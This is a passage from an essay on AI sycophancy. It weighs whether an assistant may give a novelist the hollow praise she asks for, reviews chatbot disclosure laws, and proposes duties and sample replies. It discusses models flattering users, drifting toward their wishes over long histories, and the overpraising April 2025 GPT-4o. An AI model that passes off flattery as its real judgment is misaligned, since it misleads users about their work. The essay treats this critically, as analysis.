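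Users can also ask for harshness. Winecoff describes a proposal by researchers at Harvard and the University of Montréal for "antagonistic AI" that challenges or confronts people, with their consent, to build resilience and improve their reasoning. If an adult's consent is enough to make harsh treatment acceptable, it seems that it should also carry some weight when she asks for gentleness. But the cases aren't quite parallel, because a harsh critic can be sincere, whereas an assistant that gives hollow praise is saying things it doesn't believe.

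### What the law makes companies disclose

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to companion chatbots, broadly defined as systems that can meet someone's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say clearly that it is an AI. The operator must also remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 5, 2025, requires operators to notify users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours during continued use.

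These notices would give the novelist no new information. They would do little for the man either, because neither law requires a company to disclose that its assistant flatters people or that a particular compliment is automatic. In the experiment on warning labels, a plain AI notice had no detectable effect. A legislator who wanted to protect him would do better to require companies to publish how often their assistants overpraise ordinary work. The most useful disclosure for the novelist would be which compliments the assistant would have given her anyway, and no general notice can provide that.

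### Five duties

Most of an assistant's duties to the novelist follow from what made her single evening harmless. The five duties below apply this to a company that gives conditional praise, though someone who holds another position could accept several of them.

The assistant should never present hollow praise as its real opinion. The novelist agreed to a pretense, and praise she might mistake for an opinion goes beyond that agreement. The assistant doesn't have to attach a disclaimer to a compliment she has just dictated, but hollow praise is safest when it is general, and even a little absurd. "It's wonderful" is obviously the praise she asked for. But "The quarrel in the kitchen is the best scene you've written" sounds as if the assistant has read the chapter and compared it with the others, so she could reasonably believe it even if that isn't the assistant's assessment.

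The assistant should give the user its real assessment whenever she asks. Otherwise she can't end the pretense, and she may never get the notes she put off until the weekend. The assessment must also be unaffected by months of praise. Language models can drift toward a user's wishes over a long history, and Li and colleagues count it as sycophancy when a model changes its position under pressure without new evidence. The company could give the same chapter to an assistant that has praised its user for a year and to one with no history, and compare the assessments. If they differ, the assistant should read the chapter without access to the earlier conversations.

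The assistant should speak up when a decision rests on the praise. A wrong decision could harm the novelist far more than a pleasant evening benefits her, and the praise might influence her without her noticing. The assistant should remind her that the praise carries no information and offer a proper assessment, without telling her what to decide or giving her criticism she hasn't asked for. It can only do this if it knows about the decision. In the second version of her story, her message is the same as on any other night, so the assistant has no reason to suspect a decision unless she has mentioned her job before. Because it will miss some cases, the assistant could tell her once, when she first asks for hollow praise, not to rely on that praise for anything important.

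The assistant should not initiate hollow praise or prolong it. A user's request for praise is good evidence of what she wants only if the company behind the assistant didn't create the want, and that company gains when she comes back. So the assistant shouldn't overpraise a chapter unasked, offer hollow praise to someone who seems discouraged, or end a compliment with "Shall I tell you what else is wonderful about it?" If she keeps asking for months, it should point this out and ask whether she still finds the praise helpful. Asking every week would be nagging and would pressure her to give the answer the assistant seemed to want. Once every few months is probably enough, unless something changes.

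The assistant should also offer true encouragement first. If something true would comfort her nearly as well, she gets the comfort without any risk to her judgment, and a hedonist, a desire theorist and an objective-list theorist could all prefer it. The assistant can add the true remark to the praise she asked for, since replacing the praise would be a quiet refusal. In searching for something nice to say, it might also invent a strength that the chapter doesn't have. If it can't find anything good to say about the chapter, it can say something true about her, for example that she finished it.

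An assistant has a duty not to present hollow praise as its real judgment, which is harder when one reply mixes sincere and hollow praise. The assistant needs to mark where one ends and the other begins. A few words, such as "and, as you requested," are enough.

### Four replies

On the single evening, the assistant might write:

> I'll skip the notes tonight. You finished a chapter after a full day's work, which most people who want to write never do. As ordered, it's wonderful, so wonderful that the other chapters are jealous. Sleep well.

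A defender of kind candor would object to the third and fourth sentences and keep the rest. Someone who only wants to fulfill the request might find the second sentence unnecessary, but could hardly call it a refusal. The humor could fail if the novelist is too miserable for jokes, and then "as ordered, it's wonderful" would be enough.

The night before she decides whether to leave her job, if she has mentioned the decision, it might write:

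> I'm happy to say it's wonderful if you'd like me to, but I'd say that about any chapter, and you told me you're deciding about your job tomorrow. Compliments like this can affect how people feel even when they don't believe them. Would you like one anyway, an honest assessment first, or neither until you've decided?

This reply makes her ask twice, so someone who wants to serve the request would object that she was clear the first time. A defender of kind candor would object to offering the compliment at all, particularly tonight. Both have a point, but a short delay is minor when a mistake could cost her years of income, and a flat refusal would take the choice away from her. If she answers "Just say it," the assistant should give the compliment, since it has told her what she needs to know and she can still get its real opinion in the morning.

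After about two hundred nights of the same request, it might write:

> It's wonderful, as you asked me to say. You've asked me for this nearly every night since the winter. Is it still doing you good? I can carry on, tell you only what I think is working, or stop the praise and give you an honest read. Any of those is fine, and I won't ask again until spring.

Here the assistant gives her the praise before asking, so she doesn't have to justify herself to get it. The question may embarrass her, and an assistant that strictly served her request wouldn't ask it. A defender of kind candor would rule out the praise and could reasonably ask why the assistant waited two hundred nights. Asking after about a month would have been better, because by now she may be requesting praise out of habit. The promise to wait until spring also commits the company to providing an assistant that remembers it.

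To the man who pastes in his chapter without asking for anything, it might write:

> Thanks for letting me read this. The brothers' argument at the start is tense and funny, and I wanted to know who was lying. The middle didn't hold my attention as well. Would you like detailed notes, or something else?

This reply assumes that the argument is the best part and the middle is weaker. It is consistent with kind candor. It is also consistent with serving the request, because he hasn't made any request, let alone an informed one for hollow praise. Although he didn't ask for criticism, he also didn't ask the assistant to hold back, and it has given him only one sentence of criticism and left the rest to him. All three positions support the same reply to him, and he is also the user whom the April 2025 version of GPT-4o would have served worst.
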